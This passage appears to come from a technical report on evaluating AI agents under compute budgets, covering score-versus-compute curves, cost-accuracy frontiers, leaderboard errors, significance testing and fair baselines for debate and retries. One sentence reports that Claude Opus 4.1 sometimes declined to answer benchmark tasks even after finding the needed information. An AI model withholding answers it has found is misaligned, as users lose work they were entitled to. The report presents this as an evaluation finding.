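McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together had the same budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total budget above which ten attempts did better |
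|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Tasks in a software environment require a lot of preliminary work, so splitting a small budget across ten attempts leaves each one too short. Questions that a model answers directly do not have this problem. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

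The token budgets in this comparison are equal, but the number of tokens used can differ. An attempt that stops because the model repeats itself leaves the rest of its tokens unused, so ten attempts can use far more than one under the same limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of attempts without feedback stopped this way, and some of the 19-point gain probably came from the extra tokens.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when to stop extending an attempt and start another. It rates agents' solutions with Elo, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Repeated sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, because the best sample overall is ten times as likely to come from a set of samples that is ten times as large. Four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the number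 of points they gained per tenfold increase peaked and then declined. Once a long attempt gains less than 400 points per tenfold increase, further tokens are better used on a new attempt, provided there is a way to pick the best result.

### What newer models gained

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves more tasks, solves the same tasks more consistently or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts solved it, so that a single lucky success didn't count. They measured reliability as the share of attempts on those tasks that succeeded, and efficiency as the number of output tokens a success took.

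The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest, for tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Tasks within reach | Reliability | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Short hacking tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
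| HealthBench Hard | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | +10 points | −19% |

The researchers conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. But token use fell sharply on the hacking tasks. Even on the 27 that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

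The newer models solved some tasks that the older models failed at every budget tested, so their gains went beyond reaching the same scores with less compute. The choice of budget therefore also affects estimates of how fast cyber abilities are growing.

Newer models did better on average, but AISI reports that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

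### When longer reasoning lowers the score

More compute can also make answers worse. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using their usual token limit and a limit of 300 tokens. The 300-token limit generally lowered accuracy. But on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the usual limit brought no benefit and sometimes lowered the score. The same often happened on HallusionBench, which tests whether models misread images. The paper suggests that these questions need little reasoning, so the extra text does not help and can lead the model to a wrong answer.

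On Humanity's Last Exam, the benefit of extra compute can depend on whether it goes into a longer answer or another attempt. According to the benchmark's developers, accuracy peaks at about 16,000 reasoning tokens per answer, so McFadyen and colleagues set that as the limit for each call. But raising the total budget to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points because it allowed more submissions.

A curve that plots the score of the best answer so far cannot show answers getting worse. On HealthBench, such a curve was flat even though many models were making good answers worse as they continued. To detect this, a tester has to score the answer the model would give at each budget, either by forcing an answer, as Wu and colleagues did, or by grading the latest submission.

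The best budget may lie in the middle of the range. If the tester picks that budget after seeing the results, the score will be slightly too high, so the tester should choose it using a separate set of tasks.

### A curve or a fixed budget

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI (not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*), is a prominent advocate of curves. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) calls plotting score against compute or time "the right way to eval" and includes charts of GPT-5.5 in his case for rethinking AI around large-scale inference. In the abstract for his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argues that single scores hide trends in both ability and safety as longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of agents use more and more compute.

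Brown bases his case partly on how much the range of usable running times has grown. By his account, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while current scaffolds run for days or weeks. A single score measures performance at one point in that range, and two testers may choose running times that differ by a factor of thousands.

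Brown also argues that expensive runs show what cheaper ones will be able to do later. He suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. His argument would hold even if prices fell much more slowly. If they fell tenfold each year, the same capability would cost $100 after four years, and today's high-budget results would still show what was coming. He also applies the argument to safety testing, where budgets are often far below what a determined attacker could spend.

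Brown acknowledges that this approach is limited, because the only sure way to find out what a system will do after a month of work is to run it for a month. AISI is trying to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, but says it is an open question whether this is possible.

The alternative is to tell the model a fixed budget in advance and report a single score. METR calls a fixed budget the usual practice and considers it sufficient when scores level off early. A fixed budget also suits a buyer who has decided what to pay per task, since the agent can plan for that amount. On an easy benchmark, a modest limit can keep models distinguishable by preventing them all from scoring close to 100%.

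A fixed budget is a poor choice when the score is still rising at that budget or when readers have very different amounts of compute available. In the *Interaction Scaling* experiment, a test at 1,000 tokens would have given the opposite answer to a test at 5,000. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide range, with the same protocol throughout.

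A tester can announce a fixed budget for each run and repeat the test at several budgets. The extra runs add little to total token use if the budgets are far apart. If every attempt used its whole budget, adding runs at 100,000 and 1 million tokens to a test at 10 million would increase token use by 11%.

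## Plotting accuracy against cost for agents

A score-versus-compute curve shows how one system's score changes with its compute budget, but a buyer choosing between agents often has only one score and one cost for each. Plotting accuracy against cost shows which agents are more accurate than every other agent that costs the same or less. These agents form the cost-accuracy frontier, also called the Pareto frontier.

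### Building the frontier

Suppose three agents each attempt the same 100 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10 |
| B | 70 | $50 |
| C | 66 | $40 |

An agent is on the frontier if it solves more tasks than every cheaper agent. All three agents meet this condition. An agent that solved 58 tasks for $20 would not, because A is both cheaper and more accurate.

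C passes this test, but a mix of A and B is a better buy. If a user sends 25 randomly chosen tasks to A and the other 75 to B, the expected cost is 0.25 × $10 + 0.75 × $50 = $40, the same as C's. The expected number of solved tasks is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 70 = 67.5, which is 1.5 more than C solves. On the plot, the straight line joining A and B shows all such mixes, and C lies below it.

The convex frontier consists of the agents that remain after dropping every agent below such a line. The gain per extra dollar must fall at each step along this frontier. Going from A to C adds 0.2 solved tasks per dollar, and going from C to B adds 0.4, so C is not on the frontier.

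Kapoor and colleagues use the convex version for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They start the line at zero accuracy and zero cost, because a user can always choose not to run an agent. This removes agents whose only merit is a low price. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the cheapest run, scoring 2.6% for $2.18. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, scored 28.1% for $9.22. Running o4-mini on 24% of the tasks and skipping the rest would score 6.6% for the same $2.18.

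The two versions can differ a lot. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a HAL page for 50 software repair tasks, lists 33 agents. Seven of them solve more tasks than every cheaper agent, counting the cheapest, which solved nothing. The page marks only three of the seven as optimal. One of the other four, an agent built on o4-mini, scored 54% for $259.20. A mix of agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 (44% for $65.31) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (72% for $463.90) would score 57.6% for the same money.

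Random mixing suits someone with many tasks and one overall budget. It does not help a user who must choose one agent for everything, or who cannot afford B for even a single task. C may be the right choice for these users. A plot can serve both groups by labelling every agent that no other agent beats on both cost and accuracy, and also drawing the convex frontier.

### Reducing the plot to one number

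A frontier does not rank agents, so testers often also want a single number. The ranking of the same three agents depends on the measure used.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved with at most $45 to spend | 60 | over budget | 66 |
| Spending needed to solve 65 tasks | not reached | $50 | $40 |
| Value minus cost, at $1 per solved task | $50 | $20 | $26 |
| Value minus cost, at $5 per solved task | $290 | $300 | $290 |

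**Score at fixed spending** can rank agents differently depending on the limit. Here, C wins at $45 and B wins at $50.

**Spending at a fixed score** is useful for tracking how fast a given level of performance gets cheaper. It is undefined for an agent that never reaches the target, such as A here. The ratio between two agents' costs changes with the target unless their curves differ only by a constant factor in cost, and it can't be computed for tasks that an older model fails at every budget.

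**Score net of cost** is V times the number of tasks solved, minus the cost of the run, where V is the dollar value assigned to each solved task. Agent A is best when V is below $4, and agent B is best when V is above $4. Agent C is never best, because an agent below the convex frontier loses to some other agent at every value of V.

Net value can also be converted to a score. At $5 per solved task, B's net value of $300 equals that of a free agent that solves 60 tasks. The measure's weakness is that readers value success differently, and for some the last few points of reliability are worth the most. Publishing the break-even value, $4 in this case, lets readers compare it with what a solved task is worth to them.

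**The expenditure horizon**, which METR introduced in July 2026, compares agents with people. It is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget:

expenditure horizon = sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and the person reach by spending x, and sup means the upper limit of the set.

Suppose an agent scores 40% with $100, 50% with $1,000 and 60% with $10,000, while a person scores 20%, 50% and 80% with the same budgets. The horizon is $1,000, where the two scores are equal. METR's better-known time horizon instead describes the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people.

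Small errors in scores can move the expenditure horizon a lot when the two curves rise at similar rates. In the example, the person gains 20 points more than the agent for each tenfold increase in spending, so a 2-point error in the agent's scores moves the horizon by about 26%. If the person gained only 2 points more, the same error would move it by a factor of ten. The tester also has to pay people to work at several budgets to draw the human curve.

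If the agent does better than people at every budget, the horizon has no finite value. The tester can then divide the person's cost of reaching a target score by the agent's, but this ratio depends on the target. In the example, assuming straight lines on a logarithmic cost axis, the ratio is 4.6 for a score of 40%, 1 for 50% and 0.2 for 60%.

### The cost of one correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success:

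cost-of-pass = C / p

If each attempt costs C dollars and succeeds independently with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of a success is C/p dollars. This formula assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer at no cost, which favours cheap models that often fail.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost-of-pass, free check | Cost-of-pass, $0.50 check |
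|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.02 | 20% | $0.10 | $2.60 |
| Expensive | $0.30 | 75% | $0.40 | $1.07 |

The user has to check every attempt, so C should include the cost of checking. The cheap model needs five attempts on average, and five checks cost $2.50. The two models break even when a check costs about 8 cents, or roughly five seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. When a person has to review the work, the more expensive model will often be cheaper overall.

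Cost-of-pass is defined for a single problem, and its average over a benchmark can differ from the cost per attempt divided by the average success rate. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Retrying until each problem is solved costs an average of $1.11 for the first and $10 for the second, or $5.56 per problem. Dividing $1 by the average success rate of 50% gives $2, which is the cost per solved problem for someone who attempts each problem once and gives up on the failures. If the model can never solve a problem, its cost-of-pass for that problem is infinite.

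Erol and colleagues avoid infinite values by including a human expert. For each problem, they take the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and the expert. The average of these minimums is the frontier cost-of-pass, which falls when a new model solves some problems more cheaply. A user would pay this little only if they knew in advance which model or person to use for each problem.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

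In October 2025, Kapoor and colleagues published HAL results from 21,730 attempts by agents built on nine models. The evaluation used nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service, and cost about $40,000 in total.

More expensive runs were often no more accurate. The most expensive run was on the accuracy-cost frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. The scaffold mattered as much as the model. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with a different scaffold scored 40.0% for $1,577.

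Some expensive runs scored poorly for reasons other than a lack of ability. On AssistantBench, Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort scored 13.8% for $780, while o3 scored 38.8% for $15. The benchmark's instructions tell agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the information it needed.

According to the paper's abstract, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the detailed results show accuracy was lower or unchanged in only 21 of 36 comparisons. If higher effort were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, with no ties, it would lower accuracy in at least 21 of 36 comparisons about 20% of the time. For the Anthropic models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the results provide little evidence about larger budgets.

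The leaderboard tables in the paper give the best run for each combination of model and scaffold. Most combinations had only one run, so this favours the few that had more. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, an agent built on Opus 4.1 scored 54% in one run and 68% in another. The benchmark's own page gives the average, 61%, but HAL's front page gives 68%.

The front page lists that 68% beside $1,351, the average cost of the two runs. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the cost of one of these runs was overstated about tenfold, so the entry combines the better score with a badly inflated cost.

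Reporting only the best of several runs inflates an agent's score, even when the cost is reported correctly. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 equally hard tasks, the better of two runs averages about 64%, and the best of five about 68%. The effect is smaller when tasks differ in difficulty. A leaderboard should report the number of runs and the average score and cost across all of them.

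HAL no longer covers current models. By November 2026 it had grown to 26,597 attempts, but Kapoor and colleagues had stopped adding new models to focus on measuring reliability. They had also declared one of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, solved. In this benchmark, agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% for $87. Its score rose to 95.5% after the HAL team corrected grading errors by hand. HAL's *Claude Code* page lists the older Opus 4.1 at 42.2% for $332 with the same scaffold, so the newer model was cheaper and more accurate.

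Both axes of HAL's plots contain errors. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced some of the cost errors to a logging program that recorded the same model call at two levels. HAL added both records together, which doubled the cost in 44 of the 94 leaderboard entries that Liu could match to logs.

Doubling only some of the costs moves agents relative to one another, whereas doubling all of them would have left the shape of the frontier unchanged. Because of this error alone, a fivefold difference in published cost could really be anywhere from 2.5-fold to tenfold. The HAL team confirmed the problem and added a warning in October 2026, but had not recalculated the costs by early November. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the same logs, and it is unclear whether the double counting affects their figures too.

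The problem on the accuracy axis was missing grades. The customer service benchmark τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and HAL's general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending it. HAL graded about half of this agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. Liu graded the ungraded conversations for the 41 airline tasks that involve looking up or changing records. The agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with an agent designed for the benchmark. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the records unchanged, but accuracy also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require a change.

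### Which steps on a frontier are reliable

A single task can decide whether an agent is on the frontier. With the Claude Code scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28 of CORE-Bench's 45 tasks (62.2%) for $68.33. The *Claude Code* page lists it as off the frontier. For the same $68.33, a mix of Opus 4.5 and an agent built on DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 20.0% for $12.55, would reach 63.2%. Sonnet 4.5 would have scored higher than the mix if it had solved one more task.

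Srinivasan and Menzies tested how many steps along HAL's frontiers the data could support. They used the simple frontier, without mixing, and compared each agent on it with the next most expensive one. Across seven benchmarks, the difference in accuracy was statistically unresolved for 27 of 35 steps. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the most accurate run cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than a run that cost $34.16, but the results on the available tasks were not enough to establish that the more expensive agent was better.

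Their method, McNemar's test, uses the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both solved or both failed say nothing about which is better, so the test ignores them. If the agents are equally good, each remaining task is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If all m disagreements favour the same agent, it is

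p = 2 × (1/2)^m

Five disagreements give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031, so significance at the usual 5% level requires at least six. With n tasks, the smallest detectable gap is therefore 6/n, or 12.5 percentage points for the 48 tasks in this comparison.

A gap of 14.6 points is seven tasks out of 48, which can arise in several ways.

| Tasks only the expensive agent solved | Tasks only the cheap agent solved | p-value |
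|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.143 |

The more tasks the cheap agent solves that the expensive one fails, the weaker the evidence.

Testing many pairs calls for a stricter cutoff. The 34 runs on this benchmark form 561 pairs, and if all the agents were equally good, up to 28 pairs would pass a 5% test by chance. Srinivasan and Menzies used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to limit false findings to 5% of the differences accepted. They found significant differences in 336 pairs, which implies a p-value cutoff of about 0.03. A 7–0 split would have passed, so the $34.16 run must have solved at least one task that the leader failed.

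The number of tasks needed to settle a gap depends on how often the agents disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap g at the 5% level, it is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

where d is the share of tasks that exactly one of the two agents solves. For a gap of 14.6 points, this gives about 75 tasks if they disagree on 20% of tasks, 110 if they disagree on 30%, and 150 if they disagree on 40%. Simulations by Srinivasan and Menzies point to a similar number. They found that 48 tasks could detect a gap of 20.7 points with 80% probability. Since the detectable gap shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, a gap of 14.6 points needs about 100. Correcting for many comparisons raises the requirement.

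Confirming small gaps takes far more tasks. If o4-mini and GPT-5 disagreed on 20% of tasks, confirming the three-point difference between them on ScienceAgentBench would take more than 1,700 tasks. The benchmarks in HAL are much smaller. On USACO, a set of 307 programming competition problems, the test resolved all four frontier steps. AssistantBench had only 33 tasks, so the test could not detect a gap below 18.2 points, which is larger than the 15.2-point gap between the best and worst agents.

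Two agents may differ in accuracy even when the data cannot resolve the difference. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the data could show that two agents were within 10 points of each other for only 4.8% of pairs. The expensive agent solved seven more tasks for an extra $136.62, or $19.52 per additional task. A buyer willing to pay that much might still choose it, but the true cost per additional task could be much higher. The leader is also the best of 34 runs, so luck probably exaggerates its lead.

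Testing the leader and the cheaper agent again on more tasks would give better evidence than re-examining the same 48. Srinivasan and Menzies found that successive halving saves money when a tester is choosing among many agents. The tester spends the same amount on each agent, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats.

In a replay of the SWE-bench data, testing every agent on every task cost $5,400. With $354, successive halving chose an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one 80% of the time. This target is easier to meet when the data can't distinguish many of the agents, and the replay assumed that the tester knew each task's cost in advance. With a quarter of the full budget, the method picked the best affordable agent 60.5% of the time. When its choice was affordable, that agent scored an average of 1.4 points below the best affordable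 one.

Costs also vary between runs. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24% in each of two runs, with published costs of $87 and $209. A tester can show both kinds of uncertainty by repeating the runs, resampling the tasks and runs many times, and rebuilding the frontier for each resample. The plot can then show how often each agent was on the frontier.

### Current cost-per-task leaderboards

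For current models, the most active leaderboards report an average cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* plots its Intelligence Index against this cost and draws a Pareto line. For each benchmark in the index, the firm adds up the cost of ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers, and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages these costs across the benchmarks, using the same weights as for the scores. For a buyer whose work resembles only one of the benchmarks, that benchmark's cost is more useful than the average.

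Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* plots accuracy against cost for combinations of programming agents and models. It covers 322 tasks from three benchmarks and averages three attempts at each, which avoids HAL's problem of choosing the best run. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* makes the same comparison for agents not tuned for a particular field.

The benchmarking company Vals AI gives costs for most of the 88 model and scaffold combinations on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which uses the benchmark's full 500 tasks. It stopped updating the leaderboard in September 2026 because the top scores were too high to separate new models. Only five entries score higher than every cheaper entry. The last column gives the extra cost per additional solved task compared with the row above.

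| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.8% | $0.01 | |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 92.0% | $0.02 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | $0.10 | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | $198 |

Claude Opus 5 cost 13 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro and solved three more tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna solved five more than GLM 5.3 Flash. A gap must be at least six tasks to be significant under McNemar's test, so neither of these could be, whichever tasks the models solved. The gap between Opus 5 and Luna is more reliable. Opus 5 failed 15 tasks and Luna failed 35. Even if they had no failures in common, Opus 5 would have solved 35 tasks that Luna failed, and Luna would have solved 15 that Opus 5 failed, giving a p-value of about 0.007 before any correction for multiple comparisons.

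Luna is just below the convex frontier. A mix of GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro would score 93.1% at 4 cents per task, compared with Luna's 93.0%. That difference is half a task, and it could be due entirely to Vals AI rounding costs to the nearest cent.

A plot of accuracy against cost also doesn't show how long agents take. GLM 5.3 Flash costs half as much as Luna and scores only one point lower, but it took an average of 64 minutes per task, while Luna took just over three.

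## Comparing a new method with plain repetition

Researchers often try to improve a model's results by adding steps around it, such as planning, self-criticism or a debate among several copies. Those steps use extra inference compute, which can raise a score by itself. To find out whether the steps themselves help, a tester has to run the same model without them, using the same amount of compute. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) likewise compares teams of agents with the best single agent at the same total budget.

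If the user can check answers, the control is to retry until one passes. If not, the control is usually a majority vote over repeated attempts, or a single attempt that can use the whole compute budget.

### The HumanEval experiment

The demand for this control comes largely from *AI Agents That Matter*, which first appeared in 2024. (Kapoor and colleagues published it in a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in 2025.) The paper re-tested three published agents on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. All three run the model's program on tests, and each responds differently to a failure:

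- LDB debugs the program by following its execution step by step.
- LATS searches through a tree of alternative programs.
- Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three baselines that do none of this:

- Retry calls the model again, up to five times in all, until a program passes the example tests. The temperature stays at zero.
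- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, from 0 on the first try to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4 as programs fail.

They ran every system five times. The table gives the average accuracy and the average cost of one run through all 164 problems.

| System | Accuracy | Cost |
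|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LDB (GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as debugger) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

No agent was significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and the GPT-4 version of LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. When GPT-3.5 did the debugging, LDB was slightly cheaper than warming but scored 2.2 points lower. Warming costs little because it retries only the problems whose first program failed a test. The results were similar with older versions of the GPT models.

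As far as Kapoor and colleagues knew, nobody who proposed a new agent for HumanEval had compared it with retry, warming or escalation. Even the single-try baseline could be wrong. The LDB paper reported scores of 75.0% for GPT-4 alone and 89.6% for the cheaper version of LDB, a gain of 14.6 points. In the re-test, the gain was 1.4 points, mostly because GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the paper had reported.

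Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether debugging and reflection help models write code. They added that these techniques might help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench. HumanEval leaves little room to show an advantage, because GPT-4 failed only about 17 of the 164 problems on its first try.

### Why the baseline has to be run

Suppose a new agent scores 85% at $6 per task. The plain model succeeds half the time at $1 per attempt, and the user can check each attempt perfectly and stop at the first success. Six attempts cost at most $6, but the 50% success rate alone isn't enough to work out the baseline score.

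If the model has a 50% chance on every task, up to six attempts solve 1 − 0.5^6, or 98%, of the tasks. Most tasks need only one or two attempts, so the average cost is $1.97. The new agent solves fewer tasks and costs three times as much. But the model would also average 50% if it always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest. Up to six attempts would then still solve 50%, which is 35 points below the new agent. The average cost would be $3.50, because every task the model can't solve uses all six attempts.

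Real benchmarks usually lie between these two extremes, as SWE-bench Verified did. The average success rate is not enough to determine where a benchmark lies, so the tester has to run the baseline on the same tasks.

The tester also has to decide whether $6 is a cap or an average. With a cap of six attempts, the plain model costs less on average than the new agent in both cases. Raising its average to $6 in the second case would require a cap of 11 attempts, and it would still solve only 50%.

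An exact match is often impossible, but a claim about which system is better may not need one. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proposes a rule that depends on the direction of the claim. A method can be said to beat a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of the matched resource. It can be said to have no advantage if a baseline that used no more of the resource scored at least as well. In the example, the 98% result shows that the new agent has no advantage, even though the baseline spent only a third as much. The 50% result at $3.50 does not yet prove the new agent better, but the run with 11 attempts would.

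### Which checks a retry may use

In the HumanEval experiment, the retries used only the example tests supplied with each problem, and separate tests determined the score. Escalation scored lower than GPT-4 alone because some programs from cheap models passed the example tests but failed the scoring tests, and those problems never reached GPT-4.

A check is legitimate if the people who use the system will have it too. Supplied tests, compiler errors and proof checkers usually qualify, and so do tests the model writes. Evaluation by another model qualifies if the tester counts the compute it uses. The official answers and hidden tests do not qualify, because if a system retries until the official grader accepts its answer, its score is pass@k.

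*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) shows how much this matters by comparing ways of improving an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent had to search Wikipedia for HotPotQA and FEVER, but needed only a calculator for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Each table cell gives the accuracy and average tokens per task over three repetitions of the experiment.

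| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 38.3%, 9,162 | 62.2%, 3,508 | 75.7%, 3,720 |
| One run, then one revision | 39.2%, 12,399 | 63.7%, 5,996 | 85.9%, 4,752 |
| Majority vote of three runs | 44.4%, 27,846 | 63.3%, 10,752 | 79.2%, 11,434 |
| Three runs, combined by the model | 42.8%, 35,398 | 66.7%, 15,037 | 87.7%, 13,945 |
| Reflexion, stopped by the official answer | 46.0%, 46,567 | 78.4%, 18,715 | 84.7%, 5,676 |

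Simhadri's version of Reflexion made up to seven tries and stopped as soon as its answer matched the official one. It scored highest on both search benchmarks, but Simhadri warns that its accuracy and cost are both optimistic. On FEVER, the agent decides whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the evidence. Seven random guesses among these three labels would include the correct one 94% of the time, well above Reflexion's 78.4%. The study did not include a fair control, which would give the plain agent up to seven tries with the same stopping rule.

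The single revision used no official answers. On GSM8K it scored 6.7 points higher than the majority vote with 42% of the tokens, so self-correction beat plain repetition there. On FEVER the two methods scored about the same, and the revision used fewer tokens. On HotPotQA the vote scored 5.2 points higher but used more than twice as many tokens. Simhadri suggests that a model can find an arithmetic mistake by rereading its work, but cannot recover evidence that its searches never found. Repeated runs often miss the same evidence too.

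### Debate and majority voting

In a typical debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A vote then decides the final answer. The first-round answers are independent samples, so a tester can also take a vote on them before any debate.

In one of the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, Choi and colleagues compared a single answer, a debate among five agents, and a vote on the agents' first-round answers. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the single answer was right 67.0% of the time and debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. The vote scored 74.7%. Debate scored lower than the vote despite using more compute, since it included the same first-round answers and then continued.

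Matching the number of answers still leaves debate with more compute, because the agents have to read one another's messages. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, with a prompt of c tokens and answers of ℓ tokens, and each agent reads the other agents' latest answers before revising. The debate makes KT calls of c + ℓ tokens each. In every round after the first, K agents each read K − 1 answers, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of independent samples that use the same number of tokens:

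k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1) × ℓ / (c + ℓ)

If each answer is as long as the prompt, three agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 15 samples, although they write only nine answers. They use even more if they reread the whole transcript in every round.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared such a debate with a vote of nine samples, using 23 openly available models. These are the average scores on four sets of 100 problems.

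| Benchmark | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the four, but it never clearly beat the vote, and on CommonsenseQA it lost. It also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, so the same number of tokens would have paid for a vote of about 30. (The small models averaged 87.9% on GSM8K with one answer and no tools, while Gemini 2.5 Flash managed only 75.7% in Simhadri's test. Some of the gain from revision there may have come from repairing errors that the tool-using format caused.)

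A tester can also put the new method at a disadvantage by accident. In the first runs by Ferreira and colleagues, debate scored 1.8 points below the vote. Some transcripts had grown longer than the models' context windows without causing any visible error. Once the researchers fixed this, the two methods were level.

The budget also affects the size of the gap. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate and voting at 980 matched settings. Voting did at least as well in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap was widest at small budgets, where reading other agents' answers left less room for reasoning, and almost disappeared at large ones. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead of voting on average under a shared ceiling, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

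Debate may also improve answers simply because models get to revise them. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this by having models revise their own answers without seeing any others. On a set of hard MMLU questions, this matched or beat debate with all three models. Both methods beat a single answer by a wide margin, so comparing debate only with single answers would have made a gain from revision look like a gain from discussion.

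Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same effect across nine published studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single answer generated at temperature zero. In 53 of these, it lost its lead when the baseline was a vote or another combination of samples. Most of those 53 leads were small enough to be chance, and only 15 looked significant. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so 53 out of 123 is not an estimate for the whole literature.

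### Teams that divide the work

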